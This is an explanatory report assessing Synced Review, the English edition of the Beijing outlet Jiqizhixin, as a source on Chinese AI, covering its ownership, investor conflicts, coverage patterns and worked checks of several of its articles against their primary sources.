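# Synced Review, the English-language edition of Jiqizhixin, as a source on Chinese AI

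## Who publishes Synced, and whether it is still active

Synced (in full, Synced Review) is an English-language website about artificial intelligence. Its publisher is Jiqizhixin (机器之心, roughly "heart of the machine" or "mind of the machine"), a Beijing media company that covers AI in Chinese. Since 2017 Synced has published interviews, conference reports, company news and summaries of research papers for readers abroad. Many of these pieces are about Chinese companies and researchers.

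The newest Synced article found in December 2026 searches is from August 2025, though Jiqizhixin still appears to be publishing in Chinese. Synced is therefore probably now an archive, and its site has very little information about who built it.

### Two founding dates

The Chinese company predates the English edition. Wizikey's *Synced*, an entry in a public-relations software firm's directory of news outlets, gives March 2014 as the founding date in what reads as the company's own description of itself. The company also claims there, without support, to be the first Chinese media business to concentrate on cutting-edge technology, and lists AI, robotics and neuroscience among its subjects.

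Many of its early readers came through WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, where users can subscribe to "official accounts" and read their articles inside the app. By spring 2016, according to the publisher, its account had more than 140,000 subscribers and about 22,000 visits a day. Other platforms, including the search engine Baidu and the news app Toutiao, brought another 30,000 page views a day.

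The English edition is younger than the Chinese one. Its *About Us* page gives 2017 as the founding year, and the oldest articles found in its archive date from that year. The archive listing for roughly March and April 2017 includes a report on the opening of a national deep learning laboratory at Baidu on 2 March, a note that Synced attended a Google conference as a media guest on 8 to 10 March, and interviews with two senior people at Tencent's AI laboratory. No launch announcement has turned up, and a few posts may be older, so the launch month is uncertain.

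Two details don't quite fit a 2017 start for the English edition. One post in that listing, which sits among articles from April 2017, has Tencent planning to release a computing platform as open source "in early 2017". That reads as if it was written in 2016, which a translation of an older Chinese article would explain better than new reporting would. Also, the text in the Wizikey entry with the spring 2016 subscriber count already includes the English site's web address. Jiqizhixin may have owned the address before it published much there, or someone may have later updated the addresses and left the old numbers, as often happens with company descriptions. Neither possibility much weakens the case that the English edition got going in 2017.

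Most of the confusion over dates comes from the name. Jiqizhixin has used "Synced" as the English name of both the whole company and its English site. Synced's *Gary Marcus* (2017), a report on a talk at a Beijing conference, describes the conference host as "Synced, a world leading AI information and service platform", which can only mean the company, since the English site was a few months old. "Synced was founded in 2014" and "Synced was founded in 2017" can therefore both be right. Using "Jiqizhixin" for the company and "Synced" for the English edition avoids the confusion.

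AI Ecosystem's database entry *Jiqi Zhixin* gives a third date, 2015. This date deserves little weight because the entry also lists the media company's industry as "Advanced Longevity (R&D)".

### Investors and other income

Two investments are on record, both from 2017, and in both cases the investor was itself in the AI business.

The better documented one is from August of that year. According to Marbridge Consulting's *AI and Tech News Platform 'Synced' Completes RMB 7-digit Funding* (2017), an English digest of a Chinese news report, Jiqizhixin's operating company sold an equity stake to 4Paradigm, a Beijing company that applies machine learning to finance and telecommunications. The investment database IT Juzi listed the sum as seven digits in yuan, or between one million and just under ten million (very roughly 150,000 to 1.5 million US dollars at the time). The report does not give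 the size of the stake, so the sum alone is a poor guide to how much influence 4Paradigm acquired.

4Paradigm, which sells AI systems, became a part-owner of Jiqizhixin, a publication about AI. Under their partnership, 4Paradigm was to provide technical support and help Jiqizhixin create a new content product, and the two companies planned to produce more technical AI content together.

Toutiao, the news app of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, had invested earlier. In the same digest, Marbridge Consulting refers to its February 2017 report. According to that report's headline, "Today's Headlines" (Toutiao means "headlines") led a funding round for Jiqizhixin. The headline doesn't include the amount or the other investors.

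Besides investing in Jiqizhixin, Toutiao carried its articles and, according to the company description in the directory, gave it a "Best Vertical Media" award for 2015 (a "vertical" outlet specialises in a single field). In May 2017, three months after the funding report, Synced's *1 Day Countdown* (2017) listed the director of Toutiao's laboratory among the invited speakers at Jiqizhixin's conference. The invitation was not unusual, since the list also included people from Tencent, the search company Sogou, the speech recognition company iFlytek and the chip maker Horizon Robotics. Still, Toutiao was a distributor, an award-giver, an investor and a likely subject of coverage within about two years. These ties do not establish whether the articles favour investors, and checking for that would require reading the articles.

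Both deals are now nine years old. Later funding rounds may have changed the shareholders, so the 2017 investor lists are not reliable evidence of who owns the company now.

Jiqizhixin also made money, or tried to, from the industry it covered. According to Marbridge Consulting, it offered to match companies with investors, recruit staff for them, and support international partnerships. A start-up could therefore be a client and the subject of an article in the same month. This is fairly common in trade publishing, but a reader abroad who sees only the English site would have no reason to suspect it.

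Jiqizhixin also ran conferences as a business. Its Global Machine Intelligence Summit, held in Beijing over two days in late May 2017, had 32 presentations, 47 speakers, four panel discussions and a contest between humans and a machine. The Beijinger, an English-language events guide to the city, listed early-bird one-day tickets at 888 yuan and two-day passes bought at the door at 2,218 yuan, with a limited number of free places. Without attendance or sponsorship figures, the summit's earnings cannot be calculated.

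Synced's English site helped promote the event, running a series of countdown posts beforehand and reports of the talks afterwards. It filed several of these under "Research", the heading it also used for articles about papers.

### The link between Synced and Jiqizhixin today

Synced's *About Us* page does not name the site's owner or editor, or mention Jiqizhixin. It has a statement of purpose and lists one distinction, a place in the top 40 of an AI leaderboard that the news aggregator Techmeme compiled in 2020. From that page alone, Synced looks like an independent English-language website that started in 2017.

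In August 2025, Synced published *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* in Share My Research, a column where scientists present their own work. The column's contact address for researchers is at Jiqizhixin's web domain. Together with the directory entry that lists both sites under one name, this is strong evidence that Jiqizhixin was still running Synced in the summer of 2025. It is much harder to tell how closely the Beijing newsroom supervised the English edition.

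### Staff, bylines and channels

In 2017 Synced named some of the people working on it. Its *3 Day Count Down* (2017) introduces Tony Peng as its US journalist and mentions a "west coast team", which had just held a discussion evening for more than 50 guests at an investment firm's office in San Francisco. The report on Marcus's talk ends by crediting Xiang Chen for "localization" and Nicholas Richards as editor. Localization means translating a text and adapting it to a new audience, so that report probably began as a Chinese article.

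The early site therefore seems to have mixed reporting by its own staff in North America with adaptations of Jiqizhixin's Chinese articles. A reader cannot tell them apart from the top of the page, because the byline was already just "Synced" in the listing for May and June 2017. The useful credits, if an article has any, are at the end of the text.

By 2025, posts in the research column no longer carried even those. The August article describes a paper and names its two lead authors, but it names no writer or editor at Synced. A reader who wants to ask about a mistake has only the contact address.

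Synced also produced a newsletter, *Synced Global AI Weekly*, and posted it on its site. The site's archive for autumn 2019 lists issues for 22 and 29 September, 6, 13 and 20 October, and 8 December. The December issue led with a preview of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, the departure of Google's founders from the management of its parent company, and a medal for the American researcher Michael I. Jordan. Judging by those headlines, the newsletter covered AI news worldwide, with no particular focus on China. The December 2019 issue is the latest found, though the newsletter may well have continued.

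Beyond its own site, Synced has a publication on the blogging platform Medium, and the directory entry links to accounts on LinkedIn and X.

### How many people read it

In June 2025, Synced promised contributors to its research column an audience of "over 2M global AI enthusiasts" in the article *Researchers from PSU and Duke introduce "Multi-Agent Systems Automated Failure Attribution"*. Two months later, it published another article in the column about the same paper, with largely the same wording, that put the audience at "over 1.5M". Synced does not explain either number.

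A quarter of the readership could in principle have left over the summer. It is much more likely that whoever prepared the posts pasted in two different versions of a standard introduction. Older figures are no easier to line up, because they count different things:

| Figure | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 140,000 | spring 2016 | subscribers to the Chinese WeChat account | company text at Wizikey |
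| 500,000 | undated | users of Jiqizhixin "on various platforms" | AI Ecosystem |
| 102,967 | undated | "approx readership" of the English site | Wizikey |
| over 2 million | June 2025 | "global AI enthusiasts" | Synced |
| over 1.5 million | August 2025 | "global AI enthusiasts" | Synced |

The 2025 claims may well include Jiqizhixin's Chinese followers. Wizikey's estimate for the English site is about a twentieth of the larger claim, though Wizikey does not explain its method either. Followers also far outnumber daily readers. The 2016 figures work out to about one daily visit for every six subscribers. The claims of millions show how Jiqizhixin pitched the column to researchers who might write for it. They cannot be used to estimate how many people read a particular article in English, and they have no bearing on whether the article is right.

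The comment counts are poor evidence that Synced is still active. The August 2025 article shows 312 comments and the June one 113, but a large share of those on display are advertisements (for image generators, browser games and help with driving licences) or automatic notices that another website has linked to the page. Some of the notices come from small sites that seem to have republished the June article under its original headline. A search for a Synced story can therefore return several copies of it, which are all the same source.

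### Whether Synced is still publishing

The latest known post is the August article, dated 14 August 2025. On 6 December 2026, three web searches and one news search found nothing newer. Those searches did not cover the site's homepage, the Medium publication or the social media accounts, so they do not prove that Synced has stopped publishing. Readers who need to know can check those directly. New comments under old articles are not evidence that Synced is active, because the advertisers keep posting whether or not an editor is there.

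Still, a gap of nearly sixteen months is long for this outlet. Its archive listings show about 20 posts between 26 May and 13 June 2017, and about 35 in the four weeks from 22 September to 20 October 2019, or at least one a day in both periods. The last known post mostly repeated one from June. The English edition has most likely gone dormant, whether or not anyone decided to close it.

Jiqizhixin, the parent company, seems to have kept publishing in Chinese after its English edition went quiet, but the evidence is thin. It consists of one article on BestHub, apparently a site that reposts technology articles. The article, dated 17 May 2026, covers the history and financing of "world models" (AI systems that learn to predict how an environment will change), and its byline is "Machine Heart", a literal translation of Jiqizhixin. Readers who want coverage of Chinese AI since August 2025 would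 have to go to Jiqizhixin in Chinese or to another outlet.

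## What Synced covers, and how much of it is about China

In mid-2026 Synced's archive ran to about 69 listing pages of 40 posts each, or roughly 2,760 posts. Most belong to one of five kinds, and the information in them comes from different people:

| Kind of article | Example | Who supplies the information | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and event news | Baidu's two new laboratories, January 2018 | the company, sometimes with an interview | names, dates, sums of money, and the company's claims at the time |
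| Interview | the director of Tencent's AI laboratory, April 2017 | the interviewee | the interviewee's plans and opinions |
| Paper summary | a DeepSeek paper on reward models, April 2025 | the paper, through a Synced writer | finding a paper and getting its main idea |
| Share My Research | a paper on failures in multi-agent systems, August 2025 | the researchers who wrote the paper | how researchers present their own work |
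| Longer report | Chinese uses of AI against COVID-19, June 2020 | companies, experts and Synced's own data collection | finding companies and products in a field |

Paper summaries and Share My Research posts are easy to confuse because both describe a single paper in similar language. But a Share My Research post is closer to a university press release than to journalism, so it is unlikely to include criticism of the paper.

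Synced also published awards. Synced (2020) announced the 2019 awards, which went to 50 "industry leaders" and 60 products, and called them China's "largest and most authoritative" of their kind. Because AI companies could also be Jiqizhixin's clients, a "Synced award" in a company's profile is weak evidence that its technology is good.

### Chinese companies in 2017 and 2018

In the spring of 2017, Tencent's AI laboratory was a year old and had kept a low profile. Synced's *Interview with Tencent AI Lab* (2017) reported in English that the laboratory had more than 50 scientists and 200 engineers, and that it researched computer vision, speech recognition, language processing and machine learning. Xing Yao, a Tencent vice-president, said the laboratory combined research and product development, which Facebook kept in two departments. The director, Tong Zhang, argued that theory would eventually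 catch up with deep learning practice, as it had with earlier methods. Asian Scientist published another English profile of Zhang, *An AI On The Prize* (2018), ten months later.

The interview is a rough translation of a Chinese article by Pan Wu. The line "Theory basics are the most important" appears twice, attributed once to Zhang and once to Yao. The Chinese original, whose address is at the end of the translation, is a better source for quoting either of them.

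Synced's Baidu story was less exclusive. Peng (2018), in *Baidu Research Adds Elite AI Talents, New Labs*, reported that Baidu had hired three scientists and was opening two laboratories, one for business intelligence and one for robotics and autonomous driving. Axios' *Baidu expands AI labs, makes key hires* (2018) reported the same hires and laboratories a day earlier. It also included the same statement from Baidu in slightly different words, with "future-looking" research where Synced has "future-oriented". Peng's useful addition is a list of the three laboratories Baidu Research already had.

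More of the material on Megvii, a facial recognition company also known as Face++, came from an executive speaking to Synced. *China's AI Superstar Face++ Finishes Series C Funding Round* (2017) reported that the company had raised US$460 million in a round led by a state-owned fund. Megvii's chief executive, Qi Yin, said that an AI company without "its own closed-loop datasets" could make only short-term profits. Synced paraphrased his eventual goal as a platform that could "monopolize core industries". This unusually frank account could help a reader studying the ambitions of Chinese start-ups in 2017.

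Synced's articles on the chip maker Cambricon are useful for a different reason, because they let readers compare the company's plans with its later products. *AI Chip Explosion* (2017), whose credits include two reporters in China, reports that the chief executive, Tianshi Chen, announced a plan to launch a series of cloud computing chips in 2018. The first was out six months later, according to *Cambricon Unveils its First AI Chip for Cloud Computing* (2018).

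Chen also said in 2017 that the company's processors were "at least two orders of magnitude" (100 times) better than ordinary processors or graphics chips at recognising images and speech. Synced printed the claim without a supporting benchmark result, so the article is good evidence that Chen made it but almost none that it was true.

Some of Synced's best reporting is original work on smaller subjects. In August 2018 it reported, from an entry it found in China's national company register, that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had set up an office in Shanghai. Earlier that year a Synced writer reviewed an Alibaba smart speaker after buying it for US$15 in a sale, and Synced compared Amazon's and Alibaba's staffless shops by visiting them.

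But such pieces were a minority. Of the 40 posts Synced filed under "China" between May and August 2018, 11 each announced one company's funding round.

### China's share of the archive

In mid-2026 the "China" category had six listing pages. Five were full, with 40 posts each, and the oldest page of Synced's category had 37, which makes 237 posts. The sum is then:

237 ÷ 2,760 = 8.6%

This is probably too low, because Synced filed a lot of Chinese news elsewhere. Synced's general listing for spring 2017 has 40 posts, of which nine are in the China category. Another five are about Chinese AI but are missing from it:

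- an interview with Zhou Xi of the facial recognition company CloudWalk
- an interview with the head of the team behind Tencent's Go-playing program
- the opening of the national deep learning laboratory at Baidu
- a study by Alibaba and University College London of AI tactics in a computer game
- an article on Chinese AI specialists in the United States

Counting all 14, Chinese AI made up 35% of that page.

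Synced also left later articles about Chinese companies out of its "China" category. It filed the launch of Alibaba's DAMO Academy, a research organisation, under "Industry", and a ByteDance article from June 2025 under "Research" only. The China category also wrongly includes an article on the Uber data breach and a talk by the American psychologist Gary Marcus, but errors of this kind look less common.

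If the category missed the same proportion of Chinese stories throughout as it did in spring 2017, the true share would be about 13%. One page from the site's first months is weak evidence for that correction. A reasonable guess is 10% to 15%, and most of Synced's output is clearly not about China.

The China posts are also spread unevenly over time. The oldest 117 of the category's 237 posts date from August 2018 or earlier. Synced added about ten posts a month to the category from January to August 2018, but averaged fewer than two a month over the next seven years.

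A change in how Synced filed its posts may explain part of the fall. Synced also had a "China" tag, separate from the category, and one page of the tag's listing has 40 posts from November 2018 to the middle of 2019. But the interviews suggest a real change. Six of the 21 interviews in a Synced list are about Chinese companies, and all six are in the older half. The newer interviews are mostly with researchers in North America and Europe. The archive therefore has much more on the facial recognition, chip and self-driving start-ups of 2018 than on the Chinese language models of the 2020s.

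### The COVID-19 survey

In June 2020 Synced released a survey of how Chinese companies and authorities had used AI against COVID-19. Synced's introductory article, *Is Your Business Ready for the 'Second Wave'?* (2020), only outlines the method. Synced interviewed experts, collected data on nearly 1,000 situations and cases from the epidemic, and then wrote up 13 cases at length and another 74 briefly. They fall into five areas: temperature screening, medical imaging, epidemiology, contact tracing, and research on the virus and on drugs. The article lists 62 companies, including Baidu, Huawei, SenseTime, Hikvision and the American chip maker Nvidia.

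Synced's *A Survey of China's Artificial Intelligence Solutions* was for sale as a PDF at 19.99 Canadian dollars, and its sales page puts the number of vendors at more than 700. Neither the article nor the sales page explains how Synced got from 700 vendors to 87 cases, or states whether anyone independent had tested the products.

The database that went with the report was looser still. It listed 1,428 products in 12 areas, some only distantly medical (office automation, customer acquisition), and Synced invited companies to ask to be included. So 1,428 is roughly a count of products on offer. It doesn't measure how many of them hospitals or cities used, or how many worked.

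At least one Western newsletter passed the survey on. *AI Against Covid*, from the American online education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that nearly 90 machine learning products had contributed to China's response, and described five of them. It also cautioned, as Synced's introduction does not, that two groups of researchers had audited COVID-19 models in April 2020 and found bias in many of them. It attributes one of its examples, a fever-detecting camera, to "Athena Security", but the company in Synced's list is "Athena Eyes". The newsletter probably confused the two firms, so a reader who had only the newsletter would look up the wrong one.

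The survey works well as a directory. A reader looking for Chinese companies that offered contact tracing software in 2020 will find names there that are hard to collect in English. They would need medical or epidemiological studies to learn whether the software helped.

### Chinese and Western papers in 2025

By 2025 Synced was summarising papers from Chinese and Western laboratories in much the same way. Synced's *DeepSeek Signals Next-Gen R2 Model, Unveils Novel Approach to Scaling Inference* (2025) covers a paper on reward models, which score another model's answers so that it can learn from the scores. In DeepSeek's method, the reward model writes out principles and critiques before it scores an answer, and the aim is for the scores to improve when more computing power is used on each one. The headline leads with R2, the company's next model. Synced reported that DeepSeek had "hinted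 at the imminent arrival" of R2, but this hint is a much less reliable source than the paper.

Synced's *ByteDance Introduces Astra* (2025) is about a system of two AI models that helps robots find their way around buildings. Its introduction describes the system as "revolutionizing robot navigation", which is advertising language.

Synced writes no less warmly about American work. Its June 2025 article *MIT Researchers Unveil "SEAL"* covers a method in which a language model writes its own training data and updates itself with it, and presents the paper as "concrete evidence" of progress towards self-evolving AI. The article is still a fairly good summary. It reports a success rate of 72.5% on one set of new tasks, against 20% when the model had not practised writing such data and 0% with no adaptation. It also mentions that the method fell short of an idealised comparison and that the researchers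 acknowledge limitations, and it links to the paper and the code.

These three articles show no sign of a bias towards Chinese laboratories, though three are too few to rule one out. Synced seems to have been enthusiastic about nearly everything it summarised. Readers interested in China can also find Chinese work in articles about other subjects. The MIT piece, for example, mentions related projects from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and from the Chinese University of Hong Kong with the phone maker vivo.

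### Regulation, surveillance and safety

Synced covered Chinese AI policy mostly by reporting official announcements. In early 2018 it reported on a 98-page white paper on AI standards, an education ministry plan for AI in universities, and the place of AI in the premier's annual work report. It later covered a Politburo study session at which Xi Jinping named seven promising sectors for AI, and a draft change to the civil code that would ban using digital forgery to infringe people's rights over their own image. These posts are useful for finding a policy's date and English name.

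Criticism is much harder to find. The listings contain summaries of 157 posts, 117 from the China category (March 2017 to August 2018) and 40 from the China tag (November 2018 to mid-2019). None of the summaries contains the words "censorship", "surveillance", "privacy", "ethics" or "safety". Most are only a sentence or two long, so the full articles may well use some of these words.

Synced does cover surveillance, under other names. One summary in its 2018 listing describes how traffic police photographed jaywalkers with facial recognition cameras. The 2017 article on Megvii reports that the company's technology had helped police in 25 provinces and contributed to some 2,000 arrests of fugitives, and presents this as a business success. It doesn't discuss mistaken identity or the people in the company's database of 210 million passengers. A more sceptical piece from 2019 looked at whether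 a camera pointed at a sleeping person could get past facial recognition, but that is a question about the product's security.

Google's plan for a search engine in China, reported in August 2018, was controversial mainly because the engine would censor results. The summary of the story in Synced's listing is about the fall in Baidu's share price.

Synced has political reasons to avoid these subjects because its publisher is in Beijing, and commercial reasons because it sells services to AI companies. Either would be enough to explain the pattern. A reader can use Synced to learn that a surveillance product existed and who bought it, but needs other sources to learn how it affected people.

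Synced's most relevant article on AI safety is *2020 in Review With Brian Tse* (2021). Tse, who worked on cooperation between great powers over AI safety, called for a successor to deep learning that would be safer and easier to interpret. Most of the research he recommends is Western, but the interview mentions that Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua University, had endorsed an idea similar to Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should start out uncertain about what people want. The interview does not cover Chinese regulation.

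### Articles about investors

Synced covered 4Paradigm in January 2018, five months after the company invested in Jiqizhixin. *Trio of China's Big State Banks Invest in 4Paradigm AI* (2018) quotes the chief executive, Wenyuan Dai, as saying that 4Paradigm had in some cases improved banks' performance "by more than 100%". The article does not explain what that percentage measures. It includes no outside opinion and ends with a link to more examples of 4Paradigm's products. It does not mention that 4Paradigm partly owned Synced's publisher.

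Synced's *Chinese AI Firm 4Paradigm Raises $700M for Series D* (2021) doesn't disclose the investment either. It repeats a long list of the company's banking services from the 2018 article almost word for word. 4Paradigm may have sold its stake by then, but a sale is unlikely to explain the missing disclosure in the 2018 article, which came so soon after the investment. A newspaper with ordinary rules on conflicts of interest would have told its readers about the investment.

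In February 2018 Synced announced awards for the 30 best uses of AI. An automatic notice under the Synced article shows that the awards post linked to that article, which suggests but does not prove that 4Paradigm was among the winners.

Synced did not always promote 4Paradigm and ByteDance or hide its business ties. The COVID-19 survey covers 62 companies but not ByteDance or 4Paradigm, which would have been easy to include. In a 2018 post about a Tencent conference in Stockholm, Synced told readers that it was organising the event. The undisclosed stake is a good reason to distrust Synced's praise of 4Paradigm, but not much of a reason to doubt the names of the banks or the size of a funding round, which other sources can confirm. The same caution applies to articles about ByteDance, because its news app Toutiao had also invested.

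### Other English sources on Chinese AI

ChinAI, a newsletter by the researcher Jeff Ding, mainly publishes English translations of Chinese writing about AI. Pandaily's *Ep. 69*, a transcript of a talk by Ding, describes it as weekly and free to subscribe to. ChinAI suits readers who want to know how people in China argue about AI among themselves. Synced's adaptations from Chinese are mostly company news and interviews.

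Recode China AI is closer to what Synced's China reporting used to be. Its author, Tony Peng, has the same name as Synced's former US journalist and is probably the same person, given the shared subject. Peng covered the same DeepSeek paper as Synced in April 2025. In June 2025 he published articles on ByteDance's AI business and on how Huawei trained a 718-billion-parameter model on more than 6,000 of its own chips. All of these are about China, so a reader does not have to pick them out from many more posts on other subjects.

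The *China x AI Reference List*, updated in August 2025, advises caution with any source that claims "China does X", because companies, officials and researchers there want different things. Synced mostly avoids such generalizations by writing about one company or paper at a time, but readers have to piece together the wider picture mostly on their own.

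## How to check a Synced article before citing it

Most Synced articles take their facts from a paper, a company or another news outlet, so checking an article mostly means opening that source.

1. Identify the kind of article. A paper summary needs comparing with the paper, and company news with the company's announcement. An interview may have no earlier source, unless it is a translation from Chinese.
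2. Open the primary source, meaning the paper, statement or official document on which the article rests. Synced usually links to it. Papers on arXiv, the public server where most AI papers appear, can have several versions, so use the one that was online when Synced wrote.
3. Compare the main numbers, including the words next to them ("over", "up to", "on average").
4. Redo any arithmetic, and check what each number counts.
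5. Look for what Synced left out, especially test conditions, baselines and the authors' employers.
6. Cite the primary source for the finding. Cite Synced only for what first appeared there, such as a comment to one of its reporters.

The words in step 3 are easy to skip. Synced's *AI21 Labs Asks*, a summary of a paper on training costs, gives the cost of training Google's T5 language model as "up to US$1.3 million for a single run". The paper, *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020), puts the cost of that run well above $1.3 million, so Synced turned a minimum into a maximum. The article's other figures are more reliable. The top of its $2,500 to $50,000 range for the smallest model is 20 times the bottom, which matches the paper's assumption of two configurations with ten runs each.

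### A figure: the cost of training XLNet

Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models*, published on 27 June 2019, starts with XLNet, a state-of-the-art ("SOTA") language model from Carnegie Mellon University and Google that had just beaten Google's earlier model BERT on 20 tasks. Elliot Turner, an AI entrepreneur, had written on Twitter that XLNet cost $245,000 to train, and the figure had spread.

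Whether Turner was right depends on a unit. XLNet's developers used TPUs, Google's own processors for machine learning. Google rented out the third version, TPU v3, by the device, at $8 an hour. A device contained four chips, and each chip had two cores, the parts that do the calculating. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, reported training the model on "512 TPU v3 chips" for about 2.5 days, or 60 hours. The cost therefore depends on what the 512 refers to:

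| What "512" counts | Devices needed | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| devices | 512 | 512 × $8 × 60 | $245,760 |
| chips | 128 | 128 × $8 × 60 | $61,440 |
| cores | 64 | 64 × $8 × 60 | $30,720 |

Turner seems to have charged the price of a whole device for every chip. Synced divided his total by four and got $61,440. James Bradbury, a researcher at Google, reached the same figure on Twitter and added that the paper's count might refer to cores, which would halve the cost again. Since the paper specifies chips, $61,440 is the best estimate of the three.

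This is good journalism, because Synced checked a viral number against the paper and showed its calculations. But the article gives Turner's figure first, then a Reddit user's dismay at having to ask a boss for "250k", and then the correction, so a hurried reader could easily come away with the wrong number.

At least one survey, *An Overview on Language Models* (2023), includes the uncorrected figure. Its table of training costs lists XLNet at $245,000, with a footnote to the article in which Synced corrected that number. The table also gives a training time of 5.5 days, probably from a later version of the XLNet paper, but that time doesn't match the cost. For 5.5 days of training, Synced's method gives about $135,000 and Turner's about $541,000.

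The same footnote in the survey also supports the table's figure of $7,000 for BERT, which is reasonable, unlike the figure that the source rejected. The $7,000 is Synced's own estimate of $6,912, rounded up. That estimate assumes 16 of the older TPU v2 devices running for four days at $4.50 an hour each.

Synced also compares models' training costs without adjusting for different prices per core-hour. The article puts the training cost of Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news, at $25,000, which makes XLNet look about two and a half times as expensive. But Grover's developers paid $0.30 per core-hour, while the list price Synced used for XLNet works out at $1 ($8 an hour for eight cores). Training XLNet took 1,024 cores for 60 hours, or 61,440 core-hours. At Grover's price, that would cost about $18,400, less than Grover cost. Synced quotes the $0.30 but doesn't point out that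 the prices differ.

All these figures are now out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimates that spending on training large models has grown 2.4-fold a year, and that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The 2019 article is still useful for showing what people found staggering at the time.

### A paper summary: which agent caused the failure

In August 2025 Synced covered a paper about multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents built on language models work on a task together. When such a system fails, its developers have to read long logs to find out which agent went wrong and at which step. The paper, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a language model could do this for them.

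The researchers define the decisive mistake as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three human experts applied this definition to 184 failed tasks, and the researchers then compared the model's answers with the experts' labels.

The key sentence in Synced's summary is that "even the best-performing single method" was right about 53.5% of the time on the agent and 14.2% on the exact step. Both percentages are in the paper, but they belong to different methods. Averaging the paper's detailed results for GPT-4o, the main model tested, gives:

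| Method | What the model does | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | reads the whole log, then answers | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | reads one step at a time, stops at the first error it finds | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | chooses the half of the log with the error, then repeats | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and the 14.2% accuracy in naming the step came from different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent was the worst at naming the step, where it did worse than guessing.

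The mistake can be traced to the paper's abstract, where Zhang and colleagues write that "the best method" achieves the two figures, which already sounds like one method. Synced removed the remaining ambiguity by writing "single". A reader who checked the summary against only the abstract would have found no discrepancy, so it is worth checking the results table too.

Each percentage is also an average over four settings, because the tests used two sources of logs and, for each, the model either was or was not given the right answer to the original task. Step-by-step found the right step in 25.5% of cases in the easiest setting and 7.0% in the hardest. Much of that gap comes from log length, since one source had logs of at most 10 steps and the other had logs of up to 130. Guessing alone finds the right step 19.1% of the time in the short logs and 4.2% in the long ones.

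Synced correctly reports that the logs came from 127 systems, "either algorithmically generated or hand-crafted by experts". Software generated 126 of them and people designed only one, Magentic-One, so the mix is less even than the wording suggests. Magentic-One supplied 58 of the 184 failures, nearly a third. Results for "hand-crafted systems" are therefore results for Magentic-One alone, and may not apply to other hand-crafted systems.

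The summary also leaves out how hard the task was for people. The three experts spent about 84 hours labeling, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. They settled these cases by discussion. Some of the model's "errors" may therefore be cases where competent people would disagree.

Not all the omissions make the research look better, since Synced also skipped two of the more encouraging results. On the Magentic-One logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the error 43.1% of the time, which could save a developer a lot of reading. All three methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures overall, even though they were often wrong about individual cases.

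Synced also names only seven of the eight author affiliations listed in the paper, leaving out a company called AG2AI. The 126 generated systems came from a tool in the AG2 software library, which is published under AG2AI's name. The connection probably did no harm, since a paper about failures does little to promote the software involved. But readers can't judge that unless they know about the company.

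The paper needs checking too. Zhang and colleagues write that all three methods beat random guessing at naming the agent, but their table shows that the step-by-step method scored 26.0% in one setting, against 29.1% for guessing. When a paper's text and table disagree, the table is usually safer to cite.

Apart from the misleading sentence about accuracy, the summary is decent for a Share My Research post. It correctly explains the three methods, the large amount of computation needed to combine them, and the effect of longer logs. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

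Synced's 16 June article on the same paper also contains the sentence about the "best-performing single method", so finding the claim twice on Synced doesn't confirm it.

### A list: "10 AI Failures"

Every December from 2017 to 2020, Synced published a list of ten AI failures. Such lists can make a technology look worse than it is, because they collect memorable mistakes and ignore how often the systems work. Synced's *2018 in Review* describes the aim as "not to downplay or mock research and development results" but to learn from what went wrong, and Synced gave much the same aim in 2020.

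The lists only partly live up to this. Some entries explain a cause. Amazon's recruiting software, for example, favoured men because Amazon had trained it on a decade of mostly male applications. Others are there for fun, like the robot that tripped over a curtain after a demonstration.

Synced also counts "ten failures" loosely. *2017 in Review* includes a self-driving bus in Las Vegas that was hit by a delivery truck, although police cited the truck's driver. *2019 in Review* includes a runaway airport catering cart that is described in the entry itself as "neither AI-equipped nor autonomous". The lists are therefore not a sound measure of how often AI fails, or of whether it fails more in one country than another.

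One of the 2018 entries is a well-known case from Ningbo, China, where traffic police used facial recognition cameras to catch jaywalkers and showed their faces on a public screen. The system flagged Dong Mingzhu, the head of the appliance maker Gree, as a jaywalker after a camera picked up her face in an advertisement on a passing bus. According to Synced, the police apologised, and Dong called it "a trivial matter".

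The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI going wrong, is a good place to start tracing the story back. Its entry *Picture of Woman on Side of Bus Shamed for Jaywalking* links to 24 reports, including ones from Caixin Global, the South China Morning Post and the BBC. Several of them correct Synced's placement of Ningbo in southern China; the city is in the east.

The database gives two dates for the event, 6 and 21 November 2018. The later date fits the coverage better, since NPR ran the story on 27 November and The Verge wrote that the event had happened "this week".

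The first report was probably in Chinese, because the mistake spread on Chinese social media and Dong responded there, but none of the 24 reports is in Chinese. A search for 董明珠 (Dong Mingzhu) and 宁波 (Ningbo) is more likely to lead to the police statement. For a source in English, Caixin Global or the South China Morning Post would be better than Synced's list, which came out weeks later.

Synced did add an original comment from Xiang Zhou, a researcher at the facial recognition company CloudWalk, who thought the system probably lacked "live detection", a check that a face belongs to a living person rather than a picture. Synced is the right source to cite for that comment, but it is an outsider's guess, and the article does not indicate that Zhou had examined the system.

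The 24 reports provide fewer than 24 independent confirmations. One is Synced's own list, which repeats earlier news, and another is a 2019 article about Dong's re-election as head of Gree. NPR's story appears twice, once through a local station, and the story in Malaysia's The Star opens with the same sentence as a news aggregator's copy. If the first report had been wrong, most of the others would probably have repeated the error.

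The database also contains the 2018 list more than once. Synced's *2018 in Review* (2018) is report 599, filed under Amazon's recruiting tool, and report 569, filed under the bus advertisement. This is reasonable for an index, since the list mentions both incidents. The database files Analytics India Magazine's *Top 5 AI Failures From 2017* (2018) in the same way, under a case in which Amazon's Alexa played loud music in an empty home.

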